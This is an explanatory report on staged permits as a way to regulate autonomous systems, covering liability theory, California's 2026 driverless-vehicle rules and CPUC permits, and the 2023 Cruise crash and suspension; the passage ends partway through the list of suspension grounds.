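# Staged permits with conditions as a way to regulate autonomous systems

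## Permits, licences and liability

A staged permit is permission to operate that a regulator gives in steps, each allowing more than the last. Regulators use staged permits for activities whose dangers are hard to judge in advance. These activities now include the operation of autonomous systems, which are machines and software, such as driverless cars and drones, that act without a person directing each move.

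A teenager's driving licence is a familiar staged permit. In most American states, beginners first drive only with an adult in the car, then without one but not late at night or with several friends, and later without special limits. These limits are permit conditions, which can also include duties such as reporting. A permit for driverless cars might set the streets they can use, their top speed, the number of cars and the reports the company must file. The regulator can tighten or loosen these conditions as the reports come in.

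The main alternatives to staged permits are ex ante licensing and liability. Ex ante licensing bars a system from use until a regulator has approved it as safe. For example, a pharmacy can't sell a new medicine until the drug regulator has reviewed the trials and approved it. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and victims usually enforce it by suing. For example, a homeowner can usually cut down a garden tree without asking a regulator, but can expect to pay for the damage if it falls on a neighbour's car.

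Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) describes two main forms of liability. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, while under the negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

### General and specific permits

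American law hardly distinguishes between the words "permit" and "licence". The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, counts permits, certificates, approvals and charters as licences. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016), a condensed version of a 2014 law review article, gives a more usable definition of a permit as an agency's permission to do what a statute would otherwise forbid, where the agency has discretion over the decision and a court can review it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted this definition in *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015) and added that the agency's own label makes no difference. Under this definition, a waiver, which lets one operator depart from a general rule on stated conditions, is usually a permit too.

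Permits fall between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition. Biber and Ruhl distinguish general from specific permits by what happens if the agency does nothing. A general permit lets the activity go ahead unless the agency steps in, while a specific permit blocks it until the agency agrees.

A general permit sets terms for a class of activity, and anyone who meets them may proceed, sometimes after notifying the agency. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, issues general permits for filling wetlands. For a specific permit, the agency studies an individual application, negotiates terms, often hears from the public, and issues an order that opponents can challenge in court. Most of the agency's work on a general permit therefore comes at the start, while each specific permit requires new work. Hybrids are common. ACUS notes that some of the Corps's nominally general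 permits require a developer to submit detailed plans and wait for an answer.

Biber and Ruhl propose a rule of thumb for choosing between general and specific permits, based on how much harm the activity might do and how much that harm varies from case to case. If both are low, a general permit is enough. If both are high, the agency should decide case by case, and if one is high and the other low, it should look for something in between. This rule is hard to apply to a new autonomous system because at first nobody can measure either factor. The cautious course is to treat both as high, begin with specific permits, and move toward general permits if the evidence is favourable.

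The three methods also fall on this scale. Liability alone is at the exemption end, because the operator of an exempt activity can still be sued. Ex ante licensing is near prohibition, because the activity is prohibited until the regulator has the proof it requires. Staged permits cover the middle. Real regimes combine these methods, so a driver with a full licence is still liable for a crash they cause.

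### When lawsuits are enough

Liability can make people pay for the harm they do. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors that bear on whether they should need a permit as well: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

Firms usually know more than regulators about the risks they create, which favours liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that each firm knows how much harm it might do, while the regulator knows only the spread across all firms. The regulator can then do no better than set one standard, suited to the average firm, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Liability avoids this because each firm weighs its own risk. Specific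 permits partly remedy the regulator's lack of knowledge, since applicants have to provide information about their own case.

The next two factors weaken the case for liability. Suppose a firm spends x on care, and an accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. But a firm with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), because it can't lose more than it owns and loses nothing if nobody sues.

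Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $20 million precaution would cut that chance to 1 in 200. The precaution would lower the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, so it is worth buying. But the firm can lose only its $1 billion. The precaution would lower its own expected loss from $10 million to $5 million, and it won't spend $20 million to save $5 million.

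This is the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the negligence rule reduces it. If the same firm had $3 billion, the $20 million precaution would save it only $15 million under strict liability, so it would not be worth buying. Under negligence, the precaution would free the firm from liability altogether, saving it the full $30 million, so the firm would buy it. With $1 billion, the firm would not buy the precaution even under negligence, because its whole expected liability would be only $10 million. Insurance doesn't reliably solve the problem. Nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the firm would never have borne, so it has a good reason not to buy the cover unless the law requires it.

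A firm may also avoid being sued, most often because victims can't trace the harm to its source or because the harm is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Pollution is the standard example. This factor matters much less for driverless cars, because a pedestrian hit by one knows whom to sue.

Shavell (2012) showed that negligence liability inherently saves on enforcement costs, because courts examine a firm's conduct only after harm has happened, whereas a regulator has to check every firm. Each lawsuit is still expensive. Shavell's dictionary article reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.

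In Shavell's model, liability alone is best if firms can always pay damages and victims always sue. If either condition fails badly, regulation alone does as well as any alternative. Most activities fall between these extremes, where the two work best together. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads riskier firms to take more care than the standard requires.

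### Rules written to be revised

The four factors include whether the firm or the regulator knows more. With a new technology, neither may know much. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the resulting problem in 1980, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, a society could still change a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, this happens because people and institutions adapt to the technology, and some acquire an interest in keeping it as it is.

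Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct, which meant keeping several options open and favouring many small units over a few huge ones. A staged permit applies the same idea over time by keeping the technology at a scale where changing course is easy while evidence builds up. This works only to the extent that the early stage resembles the later ones. For example, a trial of ten cars on quiet streets at night gives a regulator limited evidence about how a thousand cars would perform at rush hour.

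A staged permit also needs someone to review the evidence and act on it, and agencies often fail to do this. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for US programmes that revise their own rules as knowledge improves. They define planned adaptation as an advance commitment to reconsider a policy from scratch, combined with a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review. Of the 32 initiatives they examined, five met both requirements. Some agencies changed rules without collecting evidence. Others collected evidence but left the rules alone, including the highway safety agency, whose staff could not link its studies of past rules to any change in them. For six promised review cycles, McCray, Oye and Petersen could not confirm that any review had taken place.

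The best of the five is the Environmental Protection Agency's programme of air quality standards. Congress requires a scientific review of each standard every five years, and outside scientists check the evidence before officials make a decision. Congress also paid for ten years of research on airborne particles to inform the coming reviews. The agency first regulated visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres, then particles under 2.5, as studies showed that small particles do the most damage. Some reviews tightened a standard and some relaxed one. Even here the agency missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders.

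### Objections to case-by-case conditions

The oldest complaint about permits is that they give officials too much discretion. If the law forbids something and an official may allow it on whatever terms the official chooses, the official can ask for nearly anything. The legal scholar Richard Epstein made this argument in the 1990s and called the permit power a "racket". Biber and Ruhl (2014), in the original *Permit Power Revisited*, concede that the power is vast and ripe for abuse, but think that Epstein caricatured how permitting works. Specific permits usually bring public participation and closer review by the courts, and an agency can use general permits instead where discretion is the main worry. Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, accept the theory but reply that in practice agencies such as the Army Corps often abuse general permits. An agency can be too lax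 as easily as too demanding, and laxity is harder to detect under a general permit because the agency examines so few individual cases.

A regulator may also come to serve the firms it oversees, a problem known as capture. Staged permits seem especially exposed to this, since the same few companies negotiate with the same few officials year after year. Permits also carry fixed costs that are hardest on small firms, and renewing a permit is much easier for an existing holder than getting a first one is for a newcomer. The usual response is greater transparency, which Innovation Growth Lab's *Anticipatory regulation* treats as the main protection against capture and gaming when regulation becomes more flexible. Transparency helps only if outsiders can see the evidence as well as the decision.

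Firms complain most about uncertainty. Morgan (2014) describes a proposal to have the Environmental Protection Agency revisit its rules on carbon capture and storage every eight years, using experience from around the world. An industry group objected, "We need certainty, don't change things on us over time." The group accepted the proposal once it learned that revisions would change the framework for future licences but not existing ones, except where there was a major risk. This arrangement suits power plants better than driverless cars. Staged permits are meant to let the regulator change the terms for existing holders, so the regulator would have to rely mostly on the exception for major risks.

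Relying on liability instead of permits may also leave firms uncertain, because courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that a firm that can't predict how a court will judge it may stay out of a useful business altogether. Safety standards set in advance reduce that risk, particularly if meeting them shields the firm from some or all liability.

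### Four questions

All this suggests four questions to put to any regime, whether it relies on permits, approval or lawsuits.

1. How fast does the regime act on new evidence? Collingridge's trap closes with time. A fault that injures one person a month in a small fleet may injure dozens in a large one, and a lawsuit can take years to reach judgment.

2. How finely can it adjust? A regulator whose only tool is to withdraw permission entirely may put off using it, and when it does use it, the safe operations stop along with the dangerous ones. A regulator that can cut a speed limit or close one district can act on weaker evidence, because a mistake costs less.

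3. Who holds the evidence? The operator nearly always knows most, and it has a reason to keep quiet if bad news will bring tighter conditions. A regulator without a reporting duty to rely on may learn of a problem from the newspapers. In a lawsuit the evidence comes out after the harm, and a settlement may keep it from the public.

4. Does it loosen as well as tighten? If conditions only ever get stricter, the caution of the first year becomes permanent, and people lose whatever a safe system would have given them. Operators also lose a reason to collect good safety data, since good results would earn them nothing.

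## California's staged permits for driverless vehicles

California issues three permits for driverless vehicles, each allowing more than the last. A company first tests its vehicles with a person at the wheel who can take over, then tests them with the driver's seat empty, and finally deploys them, which means selling them to the public or charging for rides or deliveries. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues all three under a 2012 statute. On 28 April 2026 it adopted a thorough rewrite of its rules. The DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the two testing permits, and its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the third. The rewrite also made heavy trucks (10,001 pounds or more) eligible for the permits, which the old rules had not allowed.

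The permits apply to vehicles at levels 3, 4 and 5 on a scale published by the engineering society SAE International. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but needs someone in the driver's seat who can take over when the car signals. A level 4 car drives itself within set conditions without needing anyone to take over, and a level 5 car can do so anywhere. Driver-assistance systems, which a person must constantly supervise, need no permit. The DMV may judge a car's level from demonstrations, other agencies' reports and press coverage, so a company can't avoid the rules by understating what its car can do.

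Most of the DMV's conditions refer to a car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours the company designed it for. The company chooses and discloses this domain. To deploy the car, the company must also certify that it can't drive itself outside the domain. A first permit might cover a few quiet districts in dry weather.

### Test miles

A company can get the first permit without a record on public roads, but it must have tested its cars under controlled conditions that resemble each intended domain as closely as practicable. Each safety driver must complete the company's training and have held a licence for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. Members of the public may ride along, but the company can't charge them.

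The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance, which addresses the judgment-proof problem. The DMV asks for proof of coverage again at deployment, and a company can lose its permit if its coverage lapses. The $5 million doesn't rise with the number of test cars, so it offers less protection as a fleet grows.

To move up, a company has to log miles in autonomous mode on public roads, throughout the domain it wants to use.

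| Step | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver, up to 400,000 of them outside California |
| Deploy without a driver | 50,000 miles with the driver's seat empty | 500,000 miles with a safety driver and 500,000 without, up to 400,000 of each outside California |
| Expand an existing permit | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles, up to 200,000 of them outside California |

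The wording on out-of-state miles for truck deployment is ambiguous, and the table uses the most natural reading. On that reading, a driverless truck needs at least a million test miles, 200,000 of them in California, before it can carry freight commercially. A light driverless car needs at least 100,000 test miles. A level 3 car can go straight from testing with a driver to deployment after 50,000 miles, since it will always have someone in the driver's seat. Vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour, such as campus shuttles, need only 10,000 miles at each step.

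Truck companies can count miles driven in other states only if the operating domain there is the same as or comparable to the intended one, and only if they submit the reports California would have required. The DMV compares road types, speeds, climate, signs and markings. Makers of light vehicles cannot count out-of-state miles, so a company with a long record in Phoenix still has to drive all its required miles in California.

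The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules and answers public comments, defends the thresholds as a "sufficient evidence base" drawn from California's experience and industry data. One commenter, James Kaen, asked the DMV to merge the stages into a single phase with milestones and to require fewer miles from companies with good safety records. The DMV refused, arguing that a single, one-time authorisation would leave it less able to tailor conditions as domains, technology and local circumstances change. It also rejected faster reviews and lower fees for companies that had operated safely, because it considered these unfair. The required mileage therefore depends on the type of vehicle and not on the company's safety record, even though 50,000 miles is too few to show how often a car will cause a rare, severe crash.

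Before a company tests or deploys driverless vehicles, it must notify local authorities in writing of the vehicles' operational design domain, the roads they will use, and the days and hours they will operate. Cities cannot veto the testing or deployment.

### The safety case and the approval test

Besides the miles, a company has to describe its safety case, which the California DMV defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover five subjects:

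- functional safety, which concerns harm from parts or software that break down;
- safety of the intended function, which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but handles a situation badly;
- artificial intelligence safety, which concerns risks peculiar to machine learning;
- cybersecurity;
- operational safety, which concerns the running of the fleet.

The DMV also lists fourteen core elements. For driverless cars, one of these is remote assistance, in which staff advise a car when it can't determine how to proceed. The company must report the average and maximum communication delay between the car and the assistant, and explain how it tested that the service still works with those delays. Another element is how the company investigates its own incidents and finds their root causes.

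The company submits a description of its evidence and keeps the full file, because the California DMV accepted the industry's point that the full evidence might be too technical and long to submit. No single safety standard exists for driving systems, so the DMV did not prescribe one, and each company explains which methods it used. The agency may ask outside experts to review the company's argument, but it does not have to.

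Under section 228.10, the DMV must approve an application if the company has supplied everything required and has done enough testing to satisfy the agency that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The old test was whether the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". The new wording follows the standard that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, uses when it investigates defects. It is also more realistic, because no car is free of risk. But the DMV gives no number for an unreasonable risk and doesn't say whether the system should be compared with an average human driver, a careful one or something else, so much depends on the judgement of the officials who review the application.

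The DMV has 30 business days to tell a company that its application is incomplete, and another 30 once it is complete to point out deficiencies. An application lapses if the company hasn't corrected it within a year. For cars without a driver, the DMV must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving the application.

Up to this point, the process resembles ex ante licensing. It should differ later, as the regulator learns more, but the 2026 rules have a gap there. An earlier draft would have required companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. Companies objected that nobody could tell which changes were material, and the DMV dropped the requirement. A company now describes its safety case only when it files an application or when the DMV asks. Testing permits expire after two years, and renewal requires a new description. Deployment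 permits never expire, so a company that has deployed its cars and doesn't want to expand could go for years without updating its safety case unless the DMV asks.

### Changes that need a new application

In practice most companies do want to expand. Under section 228.12, a company with a deployment permit has to apply again, pay $3,275 and wait for approval before it makes any of these changes:

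- operating at a different SAE level;
- using a new type of road;
- raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour above the approved one;
- entering a new area;
- lifting a restriction that it disclosed earlier, such as not driving in fog;
- adding a new make or model of vehicle;
- changing the days or hours of operation.

Each of these applications requires the 25,000 or 250,000 test miles and an updated safety case. A company can log these miles with or without a safety driver, but a company that wants to expand a driverless *testing* permit must log them with a safety driver.

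The California DMV controls expansion by place, speed, time and vehicle, but it doesn't require a new application for a larger fleet. A company testing driverless cars has to register each additional car, but a company that has deployed a hundred cars in a district can put a thousand there under the same permit. This is a large omission for a staged permit, because some problems appear only when there are many cars. For example, twenty cars stopping in the road at once in one neighbourhood can hold up an ambulance. The DMV can cut a fleet after trouble starts, but the permit doesn't set stages for growing it.

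New software doesn't need an application either, unless it brings one of the listed changes. Companies update their software often, and requiring approval for each version would delay all updates, including safety fixes. The DMV removed another trigger for an application from its draft because it might have delayed quick updates that help police and firefighters switch off a car's driving system. The DMV relies on reports of how the cars behave instead of approving each version.

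### Reports and police notices

While a company is testing, it sends the DMV monthly reports of its miles and hard braking. The reports also cover system failures if the cars have safety drivers, and immobilisations if they don't. An immobilisation happens when a car stops in a traffic lane and can't get out by itself, so a person has to drive or retrieve it. The company has to report where the car stopped, for how long, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres.

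Once a company moves from testing to deployment, it reports miles and immobilisations every quarter rather than every month, and it no longer has to report hard braking. The California DMV had proposed monthly reports for deployed cars as well, but chose the quarterly schedule to minimise disruption to existing operations, it said. A deployed fleet usually drives far more miles than a test fleet, however, so a problem could do more damage before the next report.

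Companies must report crashes faster. NHTSA already requires them to report crashes of automated vehicles under an order it first issued in 2021, and they must give the DMV the full report of every crash in California within the same time limits. The order's June 2025 requirements will still apply in California even if NHTSA withdraws it. Every car must record at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years.

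The biggest change was to the reporting of disengagements, the occasions when a test car leaves autonomous mode. Under the old rules, companies reported every disengagement, including those when the safety driver took over out of caution. Companies argued that this count had little to do with safety, because drivers often take over for routine reasons. The DMV agreed and removed the reports, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report system failures, which are malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably and make the test driver step in. They must report each one even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened.

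The old count made a careful company look worse than a careless one and gave companies a reason to tell their drivers to wait before taking over. But the new measure depends more on the company's own diagnosis. If a driver grabs the wheel because the car has misjudged a cyclist, and engineers later find that every component worked as designed, the company has to decide whether that was a malfunction. The definition includes degraded performance, which should catch some of these cases, but a company that reads it narrowly will report fewer failures, and the DMV may not notice.

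In response to comments, the DMV also narrowed the requirement to report hard braking. A company now reports a braking event only if the car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second, and is on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. The DMV wanted to avoid counting sensible manoeuvres as signs of danger. Under this rule, it won't routinely receive reports of cars braking hard for no reason on residential streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour.

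Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. Companies persuaded the DMV to count the time from when they receive the notice rather than when the officer writes it. If the officer hasn't stopped the car, they also send a copy directly to the DMV, which makes the notice less likely to go missing. The DMV can then ask for video and sensor data. The notice carries no fine, but it is useful because the DMV can learn of violations that the company might not have reported.

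The public sees less than the regulator because companies can redact confidential business information if they justify doing so, and only the redacted version may be open to disclosure under the state's public records law.

### Restrictions, suspensions and hearings

When something looks wrong, the DMV usually begins by asking questions. It can send a preliminary information notice to get the first facts about an incident, or a request for information to get a fuller account. A credible report from a city or a member of the public, or on a public website, is enough to justify a preliminary notice. The draft rules gave companies 72 hours to answer a preliminary notice and ten days to answer a request. Companies said they couldn't investigate properly in that time, and the final rules require only a "good faith effort" to answer within a reasonable time. The DMV can still set a short deadline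 if it suspects an imminent hazard, and it can suspend a company that fails to answer on time.

The next step, under section 228.22, is an operational restriction, which the DMV can use when a problem doesn't justify stopping the company altogether. It can:

- cut the number of cars that operate each day in an area;
- shrink the domain, for example by closing a district or a type of road;
- shorten the hours;
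- require a test driver or other staff in the car.

The old rules gave the DMV formal power only to suspend or revoke a permit, and it suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. A restriction allows the parts of a service that work well to continue. In November 2026, for example, California barred robotaxis run by Google's sister company Waymo from freeways while they kept running on city streets.

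In more serious cases, the DMV can suspend or revoke a deployment permit. Grounds include a lapse in insurance, misleading information in any submission and any unreasonable risk on the road. How much notice the DMV gives depends on the danger.

| Order | Notice | Hearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction, suspension or revocation of a deployment permit, ordinary case | 30 days | The company asks within 10 days, and the DMV holds the hearing before the order takes effect |
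| Restriction, suspension or revocation of a deployment permit, urgent case | None | The company asks within 5 days, and the hearing follows within 21 days while the order stays in force |
| Suspension or revocation of a testing permit, ordinary case | 15 days | The company can demand one within 60 days |

Ordinarily, if a company requests a hearing in time, an order against its deployment permit can't take effect until the DMV has held the hearing and made a decision. Objecting can therefore delay the order somewhat, but only when the DMV itself is slow.

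The California DMV can act immediately if a company has misrepresented its system's safety, has deployed functions that it didn't disclose, or has an open federal recall affecting its driving system. For a recall, the suspension covers only the recalled vehicles. The broadest ground for immediate action is an imminent hazard, which the DMV defines as a condition substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury before an investigation could finish. The agency can therefore act before it finds the cause of a problem. The definition's coverage of worsened injuries also matters for driverless cars, because one that blocks an ambulance can worsen an injury it didn't cause.

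The director of the DMV conducts the hearing or appoints a department officer or employee to conduct it, so the company argues its case before the agency that issued the order. After an immediate suspension, the company has to show why the suspension shouldn't continue.

To get a restriction lifted, a company sends the DMV data showing how it has fixed the problem. Once satisfied, the DMV must lift the restriction, and the same applies to suspensions. This duty was added because companies complained in their comments that they saw no clear way to get either lifted after proving they had fixed a fault. The rules set no deadline for the DMV's decision. The company must also start the process, whether it wants a restriction lifted or a larger domain. The DMV has no obligation to review its conditions periodically and relax those that have proved unnecessary.

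Two commenters wanted a set number of incidents, such as three accidents, to lead automatically to a public hearing and possible suspension. The DMV rejected the idea as too rigid. A fixed count would treat a company that has driven a million miles the same as one that has driven a hundred million, though a rate per mile would avoid this. But when the agency has discretion, outsiders have no simple way to tell when it should have acted and didn't.

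Police, firefighters and emergency dispatchers, rather than the DMV, have the quickest control over driverless vehicles. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to send a company a geofencing message that marks out an area to avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area or stay out of it. It must also answer its emergency phone line within 30 seconds. These duties come from a 2024 state law and apply to light vehicles.

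### Objections from industry, cities and labour

The rewrite took about a year. The DMV published its proposal on 25 April 2025 and received 80 written comments by the 9 June deadline. It heard from another 30 people at a hearing in San Francisco on 10 June. It then revised the text twice, taking further comments from 3 to 18 December 2025 and from 21 January to 5 February 2026, and adopted it in April 2026.

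Most of the changes that the California DMV attributes to industry comments loosened the rules. Besides the changes to deadlines and reports already described, the DMV dropped a plan to issue individual permits to remote assistants, because they advise the car but don't drive it. It kept permits for remote drivers, who can steer and brake. Companies also have to review their plans for dealing with police and fire crews once a year, rather than every quarter, which the draft had required.

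This pattern is consistent with capture but doesn't prove it. Companies know best which duties are pointless, and some of their objections were clearly right. The DMV also kept several rules that companies disliked. For example, heavy trucks still can't use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less unless the road is on a direct route to a depot, a fuel station or a similar site. After truck companies and others questioned whether this was workable, the agency clarified that such a route need not include a freeway and dropped a requirement that companies list every route in advance.

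Labour unions had more to lose from the decision on trucks. Teamsters California, which represents truck drivers, sent comments, as did unions of transit workers and machinists. The Teamsters have campaigned for years for a state law requiring a human operator in heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed such bills in 2023 and 2024. The 2026 rules let a truck operate with no one on board once the company has met the mileage and safety requirements. A permit system designed around crash risk does little for a union that objects to job losses, because safety evidence doesn't address that objection.

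Local governments wanted different things. Transit agencies asked to use driverless shuttles, which the draft had excluded because of their weight. The DMV agreed to allow shuttles under 14,001 pounds that carry no more than 15 people, if a public body or a university runs them or is a partner. San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire departments sent a joint comment. The city had complained for years about driverless cars that stopped in traffic and got in the way of fire engines. The geofencing messages and police notices partly address that complaint, but the state still decides where the cars may operate.

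### The second permit, for paid rides

Besides a DMV permit, a company that wants to carry paying passengers in California needs authority from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines and ride-hailing companies such as Uber. The CPUC also issues its permits in stages. Pilot permits let a company carry passengers free of charge, with or without a safety driver, and deployment permits let it charge them. In each case the company needs the matching DMV permit first.

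The DMV decides whether the car is fit for the road, and the CPUC reviews the service, including how the company protects passengers who ride without a driver and whether disabled people can use it. This lets each agency work within its expertise, but if a city complains about traffic, each may treat the problem as partly the other's responsibility.

San Francisco opposed the expansion of driverless services mainly at the CPUC. In August 2023 the commissioners voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides citywide at all hours, despite objections from the city's transport and fire officials. The city challenged Waymo's permit in court, and the Court of Appeal ruled on the case, *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*, in 2025. Waymo's service there has continued.

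The CPUC began a rulemaking in 2025 to reconsider its own rules. It issued a proposed decision on 4 September 2026, which has no legal force unless the commissioners vote to adopt it. The CPUC's permits depend on the DMV's, so the DMV can stop a paid service without the CPUC's agreement. The CPUC can stop a company from charging fares but can't take its cars off the road.

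## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise was the first company California allowed to charge for driverless rides. General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of it. In June 2022 the CPUC let Cruise carry paying passengers in 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 miles per hour. Service had to stop in heavy rain or fog. By August 2023 Cruise was running 300 cars in the city at night and 100 by day, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023).

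Cruise had applied in December 2022 to charge for rides anywhere in the city at any hour, and San Francisco's transport agencies objected. They had used 911 calls to count 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in seven months, most of them by Cruise cars. Some had blocked buses and trams, and one car had driven over a fire hose. The city was in effect asking for a staged permit with smaller stages, rather than a ban. It wanted the CPUC to keep the service out of downtown and rush hour, let the fleet grow only in fixed steps, and give the public 30 days to review performance data before any expansion.

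The commissioners approved the application on 10 August 2023 with none of these limits, for reasons given in the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). The DMV had already approved the whole city at all hours as Cruise's operational design domain, and the CPUC didn't want to second-guess it or cap the fleet. It considered the incidents the city cited too anecdotal to change the outcome. The city had calculated that Cruise's cars had more injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but the CPUC objected that the figure was based on only about 790,000 miles.

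That objection was fair, but the city couldn't get better data. The CPUC did not require companies to report unplanned stops, and the companies had claimed confidentiality for much of what they did report. The CPUC conceded that its reporting rules might not reveal new safety problems as they emerged. Commissioner John Reynolds said in a CPUC press release (2023) that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers. The shortage of evidence therefore counted against the city, which wanted limits, rather than the company, which wanted to expand.

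Before the vote, Cruise could already carry passengers without a driver throughout the city at all hours, as long as the rides were free (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). The vote let it charge for those rides, which gave it a stronger reason to put more cars on the road.

### The fleet cut in August

The day after the vote, nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped within two blocks of each other in the North Beach district and backed up traffic in every direction. Over the next week, Mission Local (2023) reported that Cruise cars had blocked a rubbish truck and that one had driven into a construction zone on the wrong side of the road. Late on 17 August, a fire engine with its lights and sirens on hit a Cruise car at an intersection and injured the car's passenger.

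On 18 August the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet to 50 cars by day and 150 by night until the DMV finished investigating and Cruise made its cars safer. Hull (2023) reported this as an order, but the DMV said in its statement that it had requested the cut and Cruise had agreed. Before the 2026 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it reminded Cruise of that power in the same statement.

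The DMV acted within a day of the fire engine crash, before it knew who was at fault. Cruise argued that the engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light. A full suspension would have been hard to justify on that evidence, but a partial cut to its fleet would harm Cruise much less if the DMV turned out to be wrong.

Cutting the fleet meant fewer blocked streets, which had been the main complaint, but it couldn't remove a software fault that every car shared. Cruise also regarded the cut as temporary. In September its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told a conference that the goal was to grow as quickly as possible, and the DMV's director arranged to visit Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet.

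### The crash on 2 October

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing the intersection of Market and Fifth Streets against the signal when a Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car ran into her less than a second after she landed. The Nissan's driver fled. In an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, the engineering firm Exponent concluded that a human driver in the Cruise car's position probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either.

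A human driver would have handled the seconds after the collision better. Cruise's software was designed to make an emergency stop if an impact seemed to be frontal, but to let the car pull over and clear the road if it seemed to be from the side. Just before the crash, the laser sensors that tracked objects could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software located her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then began to pull over with her underneath.

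The car was already in the outermost lane, but its software's map had the lane's edge wrong. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged the woman about 20 feet. It stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Vogt reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped there, since it could have gone on for up to 100 feet. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stopped to investigate.

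### What the agencies saw

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging within hours. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted a message about it in a channel with 77 employees, and staff discussed it in two meetings before 8 a.m. A 45-second clip from nine of the car's cameras showed the whole sequence. Cruise then briefed each agency separately.

| Agency | Briefing on 3 October | When it had the full clip |
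| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA | Video call at 10:30 a.m., in which the clip froze and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV and highway patrol | Meeting at 11:30 a.m., in which nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging | 13 October |
| CPUC | Phone call at about 12:30 p.m., in which Cruise's representative didn't mention the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies | Video call at 3:30 p.m., in which the clip played without trouble and officials asked why the car had moved | Watched it on 3 October |

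The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage the DMV saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise didn't disclose any later movement. The DMV learned of the movement from another agency, which a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters was NHTSA. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for footage that ran until the police had the car switched off. Three days later Cruise showed it a nine-minute compilation from six cameras, without the front views that showed the impact most clearly. The DMV insisted on a nine-camera clip, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

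The DMV and the highway patrol told Cruise on 16 October that it had misled them. Eight days later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

### The grounds for suspension

The DMV issued separate orders for Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It based each order on the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose information.

- **Unsafe vehicles (deployment permit).** Section 228.20(b)(6) of the state's regulations let the DMV suspend a permit if the performance of the vehicles showed that they weren't safe for the public. The DMV cited the second movement, which had increased the risk of further injury and suggested that the cars couldn't respond properly to a crash with a pedestrian.
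- **Misrepresentation (deployment permit).** Section 228.20(b)(3) covered a manufacturer that had misrepresented safety information. The DMV relied on Cruise's failure to mention the second movement on 3 October.
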